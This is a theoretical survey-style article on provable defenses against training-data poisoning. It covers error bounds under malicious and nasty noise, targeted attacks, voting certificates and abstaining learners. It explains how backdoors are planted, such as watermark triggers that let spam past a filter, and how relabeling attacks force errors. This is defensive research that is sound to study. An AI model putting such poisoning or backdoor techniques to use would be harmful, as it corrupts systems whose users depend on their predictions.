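# Provable defenses against data poisoning for a defender who can see the training data

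## The poisoned training set, the defender and the kinds of guarantee

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. These examples form the training set, and each pairs an input with a label, such as an email marked "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph marked "truck". A learning algorithm, or learner, turns the training set into a model, a function that assigns labels to new inputs. Anyone who can add, change or remove training examples can therefore influence the model without touching its code. Organizations that gather data from the open web routinely give strangers this access. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

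Some attackers only want the model to work badly. Goldblum and colleagues describe such an attack on the mail filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker fills messages that will be labeled as spam with words from legitimate mail, so the filter starts to reject legitimate mail. Other attackers want the model to get one particular input wrong. Still others plant a backdoor, which makes the model err on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger, but behave normally on other inputs.

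Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, illustrate the backdoor with another spam filter. The attacker takes messages that the user would call spam, adds an inconspicuous watermark to each, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, and gets them into the training set labeled "not spam". The filter learns to associate the watermark with that label. The attacker can then get most spam delivered by adding the same watermark. Delivering these messages is an error because the watermark does not change whether a message is spam. The filter works as well as before on ordinary mail, so checking its accuracy there gives the user no reason for suspicion.

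The numerical examples use a larger training set, in which the defender holds 50,000 labeled images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. These are the dimensions of CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small photographs. The number of examples the attacker controls is the poison budget, r, and the poisoned fraction is η. The attacker controls either 20 images (η = 0.04%) or 500 (η = 1%).

### What a learner does with the examples

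A learner picks its model from a fixed set of functions called the hypothesis class. If a spam filter represents each email by two numbers, such as the number of links and the share of capital letters, then each email is a point in the plane, and the hypothesis class might be all straight lines, each classifying the emails on one side as spam. The textbook rule for choosing a function is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

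The watermark works because ERM picks a function that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. A function that sorts ordinary mail correctly but lets through every message with the watermark makes no mistakes on the poisoned set, while the correct function makes one for every planted message. If the class contains a function that makes no mistakes on the poisoned set, ERM will never return the correct one.

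How much a class can accommodate in this way depends on its richness. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labelings with two labels, and a line can produce each one. No set of four points can be labeled in every way by lines. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all of them. If three of the points lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from both its neighbors.

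Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard definition of successful learning. A learner PAC-learns a class if, for any target function in the class and any distribution of inputs, enough random examples give it a model whose error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, with unlimited computing time, this is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. The definition assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will later work, and poisoning violates this assumption. Theorists keep the criterion of success but replace the assumption about the data, and the error then cannot in general fall much below η.

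### Who moves when

The oldest replacement attack is malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985 and Kearns and Li developed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Examples arrive one at a time. Each is drawn clean, and then, independently with probability η, the attacker may replace it with anything. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the target function, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but not the future draws or which future examples it may replace. Blanc and colleagues also define a strong version, in which the attacker sees the whole clean sample and which examples it may replace before choosing any replacements.

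Even then, chance decides which clean examples disappear. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) gave that choice to the attacker as well. The attacker sees the complete clean sample, chooses which examples to remove and replaces them with examples of their own design before the learner runs. In the original definition, the number of substitutions follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in the coin flips, but many later papers fix a budget instead.

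Suppose that 400 of the 5,000 trucks in the 50,000 images are fire engines. Under malicious noise at a rate of 1%, the attacker gets about 500 images chosen at random, of which about four are fire engines, so nearly all the genuine fire engines stay in the data. A nasty attacker with a budget of 500 can choose which images to replace, and so can remove all 400 fire engines and 100 other images. Any learner that withstands nasty noise at a given rate also withstands malicious noise at that rate. Whether the converse holds depends on how much computing time the learner has.

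In all these models the attacker acts before anyone knows which input the model will have to judge. Instance-targeted poisoning reverses the order. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who can alter the bank's training data and cares about one decision only, the one on the applicant's own loan. Nature draws the clean sample and the test input; the attacker sees both and changes up to r examples; the learner trains in ignorance of the target; then comes the prediction. Write S′ for a training set that the attacker can reach within the budget, and h(S′) for the model that results from it. The two kinds of attack differ in the quantity that the defender wants to keep small:

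- untargeted: the maximum, over all S′, of the probability that h(S′) mislabels a random input;
- instance-targeted: the probability that a random input is one that h(S′) mislabels for at least one S′.

The untargeted attacker must choose one S′ for all inputs, while the targeted attacker may choose a different S′ for each. The second quantity is therefore never smaller than the first, and it can be far larger.

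The strength of a theorem also depends on what the attacker can change and foresee. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) separates attackers who may replace examples from weaker ones who may only flip labels, only add examples or only remove them. It also separates attackers who can foresee the learner's random choices during training from those who cannot. Randomness gives no protection against the first group, but against the second, some learners succeed that would otherwise fail or offer no certificate. Readers of a claim of robustness "to 500 poisoned examples" therefore need to know which of these attackers it covers.

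### Where the defender stands

What a defender can do depends on which of four assets they have, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. The assets are the suspect training data, a separate set of clean examples, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

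The best-placed defender holds the data and trains the model. They can delete examples, train many models on different parts of the set, add noise to the labels, or choose a learner that provably resists poisoning. Most positive results in this field assume this kind of defender.

A company may instead own the data and pay someone else to train on them, usually because it lacks the computing power. An untrusted trainer can then use other data or tamper with the procedure, and as Cinà and colleagues point out, the client never finds out which data the trainer used. The client could check all 50,000 images by hand and still receive a model with a backdoor. A client that later gets the computing power can discard the delivered model and train a new one on its own data.

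Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights. This defender can test the model on clean examples, search for a trigger, or retrain parts of the network, but has no suspect examples to look through. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. An operator who sees only the model's inputs and answers at run time is in the weakest position.

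Many real defenders are in two of these positions at once. In fine-tuning, a user takes a pretrained model from elsewhere and continues training it on a smaller dataset of their own. The user is in the best position for the fine-tuning data but has only the model's weights to go on for the pretraining data. A guarantee about the fine-tuning data does not cover the pretraining data.

### Four different promises

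Papers on poisoning use the word "guarantee" for at least four things.

One kind of guarantee limits average error, so that the model mislabels at most a stated share of random inputs whatever the attacker does within the budget. PAC learning with malicious or nasty noise provides this guarantee.

Another kind of guarantee applies to a single prediction. A certificate is a proof that the model's label for one given input would be the same under every poisoning up to a stated budget, called the certified radius. The defender computes the certificate from the training set at hand, and it is useful even if that set is already poisoned. If the attacker replaced at most r examples, the clean set is within r replacements of the set at hand, so a certified radius of r guarantees that training on the clean set would have produced the same label.

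A learner can have low average error under poisoning without having a useful certificate for any individual prediction. For example, a nearest-neighbor learner gives each new input the label of its closest training example. If 50,000 clean points are spread evenly over a square, with a line dividing the two labels, an attacker who adds 20 false points changes the prediction only for inputs closer to a false point than to any clean one. Each false point affects an area comparable to 1/50,000 of the square, perhaps ten times that if the attacker finds a gap, so the average error stays well under 1%. But an attacker who knows the test input can add one copy of it with the wrong label, which becomes its nearest neighbor and flips the prediction. This works for every input in the square, so no prediction can be certified against even one added point.

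The same guarantee also fails to rule out the watermarked spam, but for a different reason. It covers average error on ordinary mail, which almost never carries the watermark, so the filter can keep that error near zero and still pass nearly all the watermarked spam.

A certificate guarantees that a label will not change within the certified radius, but the label may still be wrong. Hanneke and colleagues therefore treat the stability of a prediction separately from its correctness. A model that labels every image a cat, whatever the training set, has an unlimited certified radius but is wrong on 90% of a test set with ten equally sized classes. For this reason, researchers report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

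The remaining two guarantees concern the poison and the trigger. A filter may come with a proof that it removes all or most of the poisoned examples before training while discarding only a limited number of clean ones. The filter needs access to the training data, and its value depends on whether the poisoned examples it misses can still do harm. If it catches 480 of 500 planted images, some learners will pick up a backdoor from the remaining 20. Alternatively, the defender may leave the model unchanged and guarantee to detect and reject triggered inputs when they arrive. This can work for a defender who never saw the training set, but the backdoor stays in the model and each false alarm rejects a legitimate input.

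### The bound on the poison

All of these guarantees assume a limit on what the attacker controls. Without one, the attacker could replace the entire training set, and no method could recover the original data. Kearns and Li give their learner an upper bound on the error rate, reasoning that nobody in practice expects to know the true rate.

The defender cannot work out such a bound from the training set alone. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple example. A long record of zeros and ones, about 90% of them zeros, could come from a clean source that produces a one with probability 0.1, or from a source that never produces a one if an attacker overwrote a tenth of the record. More data do not help, because the two cases produce the same data at every length. Similarly, if a tenth of the emails with a certain phrase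 are labeled "not spam", the phrase may occur in some honest newsletters or an attacker may have put it there. This limit has long been known in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupt data. *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (2013) states that even the mild condition that fewer than half the points are corrupt is "always impossible to know simply from the data".

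Some methods nevertheless do well without the bound. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, convert any robust estimator that needs a tight bound into one that does without and is nearly as accurate. What the defender loses is the ability to state how accurate the answer is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, measured this loss for the mean of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In one dimension, a defender who knows η can give an interval whose width is of the order of

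1/√n + η

for n examples. A defender who knows only that η is at most 5% must accept a width of the order of

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/η)).

The reason is that a bell curve with some contamination can look just like a clean bell curve with a different mean. The penalty applies even when the data are clean. Starting from 50,000 clean examples, the informed defender needs 200,000 to halve the width, while the uninformed one has to raise the number of examples to its fourth power, about six billion billion.

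Some narrower assumptions can be tested. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) gives an efficient test for the case where the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a flat boundary separates the classes, and each label flips with some probability below one half that may depend on the input. If the training set passes, the learner's output comes with a certificate that it is close to the best possible. The test checks the pattern of label errors and does not count the examples an attacker wrote.

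The defender therefore has to choose r from knowledge of how the data were collected. If 2,500 contributors each supplied 20 of the 50,000 images, r is 20 for one dishonest contributor and 500 for 25 working together. A defender who can rule out such collusion, but not a single dishonest contributor, can justify r = 20. If anyone could open a thousand accounts, neither value is justified, and a theorem for r = 500 would still be true but would not protect this dataset.

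## How much error a given fraction of poison forces on any learner

A defender who has settled on a fraction η can calculate how much average error it makes unavoidable. No amount of data or computing power can get a learner below that figure, so anyone who promises less error under the same attack is relying on a further assumption about the data. The theorems concern two labels, so for the 50,000 images the task here is to decide whether an image shows a truck.

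### Two truths that fit the same data

Suppose the images come from a source that keeps supplying the same stock photograph of a camper van. Two candidate labelings agree on every image except the van, which is a truck according to A and not a truck according to B. If A is correct and malicious noise is at 1%, the attacker controls about 500 randomly chosen examples and the other 49,500 are clean. If the van makes up 1/99 of what the source supplies, about 500 of the clean examples show it, with the label "truck". The attacker replaces each of the 500 examples they control with a copy of the van labeled "not a truck". The learner then receives about 1,000 copies, half with each label. If B were correct, the attacker could produce the same mixture by adding 500 copies labeled "truck". Collecting ten times as many images only gives the learner ten times as many copies in the same proportions.

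In general, let the two candidates differ on a region that has probability p. Genuine examples from the region make up a share (1 − η)p of the training set, and the attacker can match them with false ones as long as that share is no larger than η. The largest region that works therefore satisfies

(1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η).

For η = 1% this is 1.01%. A model that always gives the van the same label is wrong on the whole region if the other candidate is true. Kearns and Li proved their 1993 bound for malicious noise with this kind of argument, which they call the method of induced distributions. The method applies to almost any hypothesis class because it requires little more than two functions that agree on one input and disagree on another.

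ERM matches the bound. The correct function makes at most 500 mistakes on the training set, one for each poisoned example, so the function ERM returns also makes at most 500. In the worst case, all of them fall on the 49,500 clean examples, for an error rate of 500/49,500, or 1.01% again. The clean examples are still a random sample under malicious noise, so the model's error on new images is the same apart from sampling error.

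Keeping the sampling error small can take many examples. A defender who needs an error of at most ε can tolerate malicious noise only below ε/(1 + ε), which for ε = 1% means fewer than about 495 of the 50,000 images. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, ERM needs at least dε/Δ² examples when the noise rate is a small distance Δ below this limit, where d is the VC dimension. At a noise rate of 0.9%, that is roughly 12,000 examples for each unit of VC dimension, ignoring constant factors.

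The bound does not predict the damage to a particular dataset. Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out that the impossibility proof relies on wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution of inputs. If no region of the right size is in dispute, 1% of poison may do much less harm, but a defender who knows nothing about the distribution cannot guarantee this.

### Tossing a coin on the disputed region

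The learner can detect that the van's labels conflict and return a model that tosses a fair coin whenever the van comes up. Whichever candidate is correct, the model is wrong on half the van's appearances, so the error drops from 1.01% to 0.505%. The model has to toss the coin again for each prediction, because if the learner tosses it once during training and fixes the label, there is still a 50% chance that the model is wrong on all of the van's appearances.

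Such a model is called a randomized hypothesis. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) compares it to a weather forecast, because a model that outputs "truck with probability one half" gives the user more information than one that must choose a single label.

A coin flip is easy to use when only one photograph is in dispute, but much harder to use when a rich class contains many candidates that disagree in many places. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that under malicious noise at rate η, no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η). With a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached only 6/7 of η/(1 − η), and reaching half required a sample larger than the whole set of possible inputs. Blanc's learner reaches half of η/(1 − η), plus any chosen excess ε, with on the order of d/ε² examples.

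Randomness matters here because the van is a "heavy" input, one that comes up often. If every input is rare, the learner can toss the coin once for each input and keep the result, and the wrong guesses average out over the region. Blanc shows that this adds an error of order √(p_max · ln(1/δ)), where p_max is the probability of the most common input and δ is the chance of failure. If the most common image appears once in 100 million draws and δ = 1%, the added error is about 0.02%. Deterministic models therefore have higher error rates mainly when inputs repeat.

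### When the attacker chooses what to remove

Under nasty noise each replacement can count twice, because the attacker can remove a correct example of the disputed region and put a false one in its place. Suppose the van now makes up 2% of the source, so about 1,000 of the 50,000 images show it. The attacker changes the label on 500 of them, and the labels are again evenly split whichever candidate is true. A deterministic model can then be wrong on the full 2%. This is the 2η bound of Bshouty and colleagues. The attack changes only labels, so the bound also holds against an attacker who cannot change the images.

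ERM again does as well as any deterministic rule. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that its error has two equal sources. The function that ERM picks makes at most 500 mistakes on the images the learner received, and all of these mistakes could be on clean images. The function could also be wrong on all 500 clean images that the attacker removed, since the learner never saw them. In the worst case, it makes 1,000 mistakes on the original clean sample, or 2%.

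A coin toss on the van reduces the error to 1%. Whether η was the optimum for randomized models remained an open question for more than twenty years. Blanc proved that the answer depends on whether the learner is given the distribution of the inputs. If it is not, the optimum is 3η/2, because the attacker can combine a disputed input with a hidden one.

The construction works with any set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the set has 1,003 photographs, and the clean sample contains the van 451 times, a horsebox 500 times, and each of the other 1,001 photographs 49 times. The attacker replaces all 500 copies of the horsebox with 49 mislabelled copies of it and 451 mislabelled copies of the van. The learner now sees 902 copies of the van, half with each label, and 1,002 other photographs that each appear 49 times with a consistent label. One of those consistent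 labels is false, but the data doesn't show which. The best the learner can do is guess the van's label at random and accept the others. Its expected error is 0.45% from the van plus 1% from the horsebox, and the total approaches 1.5% as the number of photographs in the set grows.

A learner that knows the distribution can detect that something is wrong with the horsebox, because the training set should contain 500 copies and contains only 49. It still cannot tell which label is correct, but it can toss a coin there too, which brings its total error to just under 1%. The learner does not need a full description of the distribution. A clean sample of unlabeled inputs is enough, and the required size grows as d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A company with its own trustworthy stream of unlabeled images can therefore aim for an error of η, while one with only the suspect training set has to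 accept 3η/2.

### Charging each candidate truth

No model can be close to every function in a class, since the class may contain two functions that disagree everywhere. Blanc's learners instead look for one model whose error against each candidate function stays within a limit set by how much corruption the attacker would have needed if that candidate were the true function. The true function is one of the candidates, and the corruption calculated for it cannot be much larger than the corruption that took place. The model's error against the true function is therefore also small, although the learner never identifies which candidate is true.

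For malicious noise, the rule is that the model may make on average at most half as many mistakes on the examples that fit a candidate as there are training examples that contradict it. At most about 500 examples contradict the true function, so the model makes on average at most about 250 mistakes on the 49,500 clean examples. That is 0.505%, the same rate as the coin toss. The same learner also achieves the 3η/2 rate under nasty noise. It makes at most 250 mistakes on the clean examples that remain and at most 500 on those the attacker removed, for a total of at most 750 out of 50,000.

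With a known distribution the learner can also charge a candidate for inputs that turn up too often. For a candidate c and a region f, it computes

(share of examples that contradict c or lie in f) − (probability of f),

and takes the largest value over a suitable family of regions. If c were the truth and nobody had touched the data, no example would contradict c, and the share of examples in f would be close to the probability of f, so the difference would be about zero. Replacing one example changes it by at most 1/n. A value of 1% therefore shows that the attacker would have had to replace about 500 of the 50,000 images.

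The proof has to show that one model can keep within every candidate's allowance at once. It treats this as a game between the model and the candidates, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem it is enough to show that, for any fixed weighting of the candidates, some model keeps within the allowances on average. Against malicious noise, such a model takes a weighted vote of the candidates and exaggerates the result. With Blanc's formula, if candidates with three quarters of the weight label an image "truck", the model does so about 90% of the time. To find the weights, the learner repeatedly looks for the candidate whose allowance the current model exceeds by the most and gives that candidate more weight. Each search is a single run of ERM, and Klivans and colleagues have since reduced the known-distribution learner to ERM runs as well.

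To reach the optimal rates, a learner also needs models from outside the original class. Suppose that every function in a class marks exactly one of 100 emails as spam, and that the training set contains all 100 equally often, each labeled "not spam". One of those labels must be false. Picking at random among the functions in the class gives an error of at least 1% against some malicious attacker with η = 1%, about twice the optimum. A majority vote of three different functions marks nothing as spam. In this attack the one real spam message comes only from the attacker, so the vote makes no mistakes on mail from the genuine source.

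A defender also has to choose in advance which kind of attack to defend against. Suppose one image makes up 3% of the training set and two thirds of its copies are labeled "truck". The model must answer "truck" at least 75% of the time to meet the optimal error rate for 1% malicious noise. If the attacker can instead flip 2% of the labels, the optimal error rate is η, and meeting it requires answering "truck" at most 67% of the time. Blanc uses this conflict to prove that no single learner is optimal against both attacks.

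### The rates in numbers

For the two poison budgets in the 50,000 images, the optimal errors are as follows.

| Noise and type of model | Optimal error | η = 1% (500 images) | η = 0.04% (20 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 1.01% | 0.04% |
| Malicious, randomized | half of η/(1 − η) | 0.505% | 0.02% |
| Nasty, deterministic | 2η | 2% | 0.08% |
| Nasty, randomized, unknown distribution | 3η/2 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
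| Nasty, randomized, known distribution | η | 1% | 0.04% |

The errors in the table remain even with unlimited data. With 50,000 examples, an excess ε is added to them, and it can be larger than any of them. For a class of VC dimension d = 100, a sample size on the order of d/ε² gives an excess of about 4.5%, before constant factors. Blanc also gives a version for malicious noise that needs only about d/ε examples, which lowers the excess to roughly 0.2% but raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.51. A network that can fit every possible labeling of its 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so neither version gives a guarantee for it at this sample size, though the impossibility results still apply.

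### Where the mistakes may fall

An average error of 1% may be spread evenly over all inputs or concentrated on a few. If 400 of the 50,000 images are fire engines, a model that gets every fire engine wrong and everything else right has an error of 0.8%. This error is within the optimal rate for nasty noise at η = 1%, even when the distribution is known.

The same holds for inputs with a trigger. If a mail service handles ten million messages a day and its filter has a guaranteed error of 0.505%, the lowest figure in the table for η = 1%, the guarantee allows 50,500 mistakes a day. An attacker can send 50,000 spam messages with the trigger in a day, and the filter can deliver all of them without exceeding its bound. If such messages start to arrive only after training, the guarantee may not cover them.

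Assuming a stricter bound on the poison soon becomes unrealistic. Suppose only 100 of the ten million messages (0.001%) carry the watermark. To guarantee that the filter doesn't deliver all of them, the error bound would have to be below 0.001%, which requires η below 0.002% even at the most favorable rate. In a training set of 50,000 examples, that is less than one poisoned example.

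## Protecting a single input that the attacker has chosen

An attacker like the loan applicant, who cares about one decision only, can spend the whole poison budget on it. A learner's targeted error measures how well it withstands this attacker. Draw a clean training set S and a test input x with correct label y, and let S′ stand for any training set that differs from S in at most ηn examples. Then

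targeted error = average over S and (x, y) of [maximum over S′ of the probability that the model trained on S′ mislabels x].

If the learner uses no randomness, this is the share of inputs on which the attacker can force a mistake. Such a mistake happens either because the model was already wrong on x or because the poison changed a correct answer. The defender therefore needs a learner that is accurate on clean data and stable when some of the data change.

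Hanneke and colleagues found that when the class contains a function that makes no mistakes on the clean source, the best possible targeted error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The optimal untargeted error is at most 2η no matter how rich the class is, so an attacker who knows the test input can increase the error by a factor of about d.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The learner that reaches this rate cuts the training set into blocks, trains a separate model on each block and predicts by a vote among the models. A replaced example affects only the block it is in, so an attacker with r replacements can change at most r votes. With more blocks, the attacker has to change more votes, but each model has fewer examples to learn from. Hanneke and colleagues use 7ηn blocks, which leaves room for rounding, and prove a targeted error of at most 42dη. If the data divide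 evenly, the same argument gives its smallest constant with 4ηn blocks. The argument runs as follows for the 50,000 images with η = 0.1% (a budget of 50) and d = 10.

1. Cut the data into 4ηn = 200 blocks of 250 images.
2. Train a model on each block with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Its expected error after m clean examples is at most d/(m + 1), here 10/251 or about 4%.
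3. Without an attack, then, an average of at most 4% of the models are wrong about a random test input. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with average μ reaches a level a with probability at most μ/a. The chance that 25% or more of the models are wrong is therefore at most 4%/25% = 16%.
4. The attacker can reach 50 of the 200 blocks. To spoil the vote they need at least 100 wrong votes, so at least 50 models must have been wrong without their help. By step 3, the chance of that is at most 16%.

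In general the bound is 4 × 4dη = 16dη. Only step 2 involves the VC dimension. If we used any other learner in that step, the vote's targeted error would be at most four times that learner's ordinary error after training on 250 clean images. Practical voting certificates build on the same design.

The majority vote is usually outside the original class, since a majority vote of straight lines need not be a straight line. Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner for linear separators that always returns one, but its bound is larger, at 20d³η. For lines in the plane (d = 3) and η = 0.1%, this bound is 54%, compared with 12.6% for the vote.

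### Inputs that the learner rarely sees

No learner can avoid the factor d, as an example with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way shows. All but one of these inputs have probability η/2 each, the last has the remaining probability, and fair coin tosses decide the true labels. Among 50,000 examples with η = 0.1%, each rare input appears about 25 times. An attacker who can replace 50 examples and knows that the test input is one of the rare ones can relabel every copy of it, and the other inputs carry no information about its label. A learner that follows the labels it receives will be wrong, and one that ignores them can only guess, so the error on a rare input is at least one half.

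The rare inputs together have probability (d − 1)η/2, so at this sample size the targeted error is at least about (d − 1)η/4. Hanneke and colleagues give a smaller lower bound, dη/32 capped at 1%, which holds for every sample size of at least 1/η, even if the learner makes random choices that the attacker cannot see. An untargeted attacker does much less damage to the same source. Fifty replacements can balance the labels of about four rare inputs, which together make up 0.2% of what the model will see.

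For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the best guaranteed targeted error lies between a lower bound of about 0.2% and an upper bound of 16%. Raising d to 1,000 raises the upper bound to 1,600%, which guarantees nothing, because each block still has only 250 images, too few to determine a function from a class that can label 1,000 inputs in any way. The lower bound rises to about 25%, because the rare inputs now make up half of everything the source produces and the attacker can overturn the prediction on any one of them.

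At η = 0.1%, the upper bound is below 100% only if d is at most 62. Even for a single poisoned image among the 50,000, d has to be below 3,125. A network that can fit every labeling of the 50,000 images is far above that limit, so the theorem gives it no protection against even one poisoned image. One image may still not be enough to attack such a network on real photographs, because the lower bound depends on a source full of inputs with unrelated labels, whereas photographs of trucks usually look somewhat alike. A defender of a large network has to rely on that regularity. For example, if the network reaches 5% error after training on 250 clean images, a vote of 200 such networks has a targeted error of at most 20%, whatever the network's VC dimension.

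### When no function in the class is perfect

Suppose honest labelers call the photograph of the camper van a truck half the time. On average, no model can then be right about it more than half the time. Theorists call this the agnostic setting. They write OPT for the error of the best function in the class and measure the learner's excess error, which is its error minus OPT. The attacker knows which label will count as correct when the model is tested.

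In this setting the voting learner still achieves an error of at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order dη. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no deterministic learner can guarantee the better bound of OPT itself plus a small term. Their proof uses only one input, so a deterministic learner is a fixed rule that turns 50,000 labels into one answer. The rule must answer "truck" if every label is "truck" and "not a truck" if none is, or it fails without any attack. As the source's rate of "truck" labels rises from 0 to 1, the rule's probability of answering "truck" changes continuously, so at some rate it is one half. At that rate, a theorem of Talagrand's implies that almost every sequence of n labels is within about √(n ln 2n) changes of a sequence that produces the opposite answer. For 50,000 labels that is about 760 changes, or 1.5%, and the percentage shrinks as the dataset grows.

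The effect occurs with even less poison under majority rule. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the number of "truck" labels seldom differs from 25,000 by more than 350. An attacker with 500 replacements can nearly always decide the majority, so the learner is wrong nearly every time, while a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong half the time.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a randomized learner can avoid this result. For the van, the learner can draw 100 of the 50,000 labels at random and take their majority. If the attacker has altered 500 labels without knowing which ones the learner will draw, the draw contains one altered label on average. The number of "truck" labels among 100 fair tosses typically differs from 50 by about five, so one altered label changes the majority in fewer than one case in ten.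 A draw of about 1/η labels gives an excess error of order √η.

For a class of m functions, the learner instead picks each function h with probability proportional to

exp(−t · L(h)), where t = √(ln m / η)

and L(h) is the share of training examples that h mislabels. The attacker can change L(h) by at most η, so they can change the probability of any function by a factor of at most e^(2tη). For 1,000 functions and η = 0.1% that factor is about 1.18. A smaller t would make the choice more stable, but the learner would pick poor functions more often.

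Most classes of interest are infinite, so the learner first reduces the class to a finite list. It draws a small random subset of the data, about 50 images for d = 10 and η = 0.1%, and keeps one function for each way the class can label those images. The subset is small enough that it probably contains no poison.

The resulting excess error is at most 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), and no learner can guarantee less than √(dη)/36. The square root comes from the range of sources over which the learner switches its answer. A good learner has to switch from "not a truck" to "truck" as the source's rate of "truck" labels rises from about √η below one half to √η above it. That range contains about 1/√η steps of width η, so on at least one step the learner's probability of answering "truck" must change by about √η. An attacker who can shift the apparent rate by one step gains that much. With d separate inputs,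 each supplies only 1/d of the data, but the attacker can use the whole budget on one of them, which replaces η with dη. More data do not help, because for every learner there is a single source on which the attacker can force an excess of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

These results establish how the error grows, but they do not give a usable guarantee for 50,000 images. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is 10%, while the explicit lower bound is 0.28% and the explicit upper bound is more than 2,000%. At this sample size, the upper bound exceeds 100% even for d = 1 and a single poisoned example. For d = 1,000 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is 100%, so the rate itself gives no guarantee.

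### If the attacker sees the random choices

The draw of 100 labels works only while it is secret. An attacker who knows which labels the learner will use can replace all 100 and still have 400 replacements left. A learner whose random choices are known is a deterministic rule, but that does not necessarily mean randomness can never help against such an attacker.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that using the learner's randomness differently can help against an attacker who sees its random choices. Their method starts with any learner that does well while its choices are secret, and computes the probability p that it would call the test input a truck. The new learner draws one random number u between 0 and 1 and answers "truck" exactly when u is at most p. Suppose the correct answer is "truck", p is 60% on clean data, and the attacker's best poison lowers it to 55%. An attacker who knows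 u can tell whether the attack will work, but still cannot push p below 55%. The new learner is therefore wrong only when u is above 55%, which happens 45% of the time, the same as when the choices were secret.

The source of the data must be fixed before the learner draws u. If an attacker could choose the source after seeing u, they could look for the rate of "truck" labels at which the rule for that u is on the boundary between two predictions, and the attack on deterministic learners would work again.

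### A correct answer or none

With a targeted error of 16%, the user still cannot tell whether a given answer is wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents learners that, for each input, either give an answer with a guarantee that it is correct or abstain.

The learner considers every function in the class that makes at most r mistakes on the suspect training set. If the attacker controlled at most r examples and the class contains the true function, the true function is one of these. If all of these functions give the test input the same label, that label must be correct. The learner reports the label along with the largest r for which the functions agree.

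It can find this number with two runs of ERM. In one run it adds so many copies of the test input labeled "truck" that ERM has to fit that label, and in the other it does the same with "not a truck". Suppose the best function makes 30 mistakes on the original data in the first run and 400 in the second. The answer is then "truck", which is correct as long as the attacker controlled at most 399 examples. If the class contains the true function, the 30 mistakes also mean that the attacker controlled at least 30 examples.

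A guarantee of correctness is stronger than a certificate of stability, which even a model that labels every image a cat would have. Both require a bound on the poison, but a guarantee of correctness also requires the true function to be in the class. If it is not, the learner can be confidently wrong even on clean data. For that case, Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, under which the attacker can cause a mistake only where every low-error function in the class is also wrong.

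The attacker can also try to make the learner abstain, which may be all that a rival of the loan applicant wants. This works on an input exactly when some function gives it the wrong label but differs from the truth on at most 2ηn clean examples. The attacker can relabel half of the examples where that function and the truth disagree, so that both fit the data equally well. No learner with this guarantee can therefore do better. The defender can find some of the safe inputs from the suspect data alone. If all functions that make at most 3ηn mistakes on that data agree on an input, no attack within the budget can make the learner abstain there.

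How often the learner answers depends heavily on the data distribution. For linear separators and inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the share of inputs on which it may have to abstain is at most π√d · 2η, plus a sampling term. Balcan and colleagues calculate that with d = 9 and η = 1%, it answers on more than 80% of inputs, given enough data. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1%, where the general bound on targeted error gave no protection, the formula again gives an answer rate of about 80% as the sample grows.

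If two functions in the class both fit the training set perfectly but disagree on the test input, the learner has to abstain. A learner that uses a large network, flexible enough to fit any labels on the training images and one more image, will therefore abstain on every new image.

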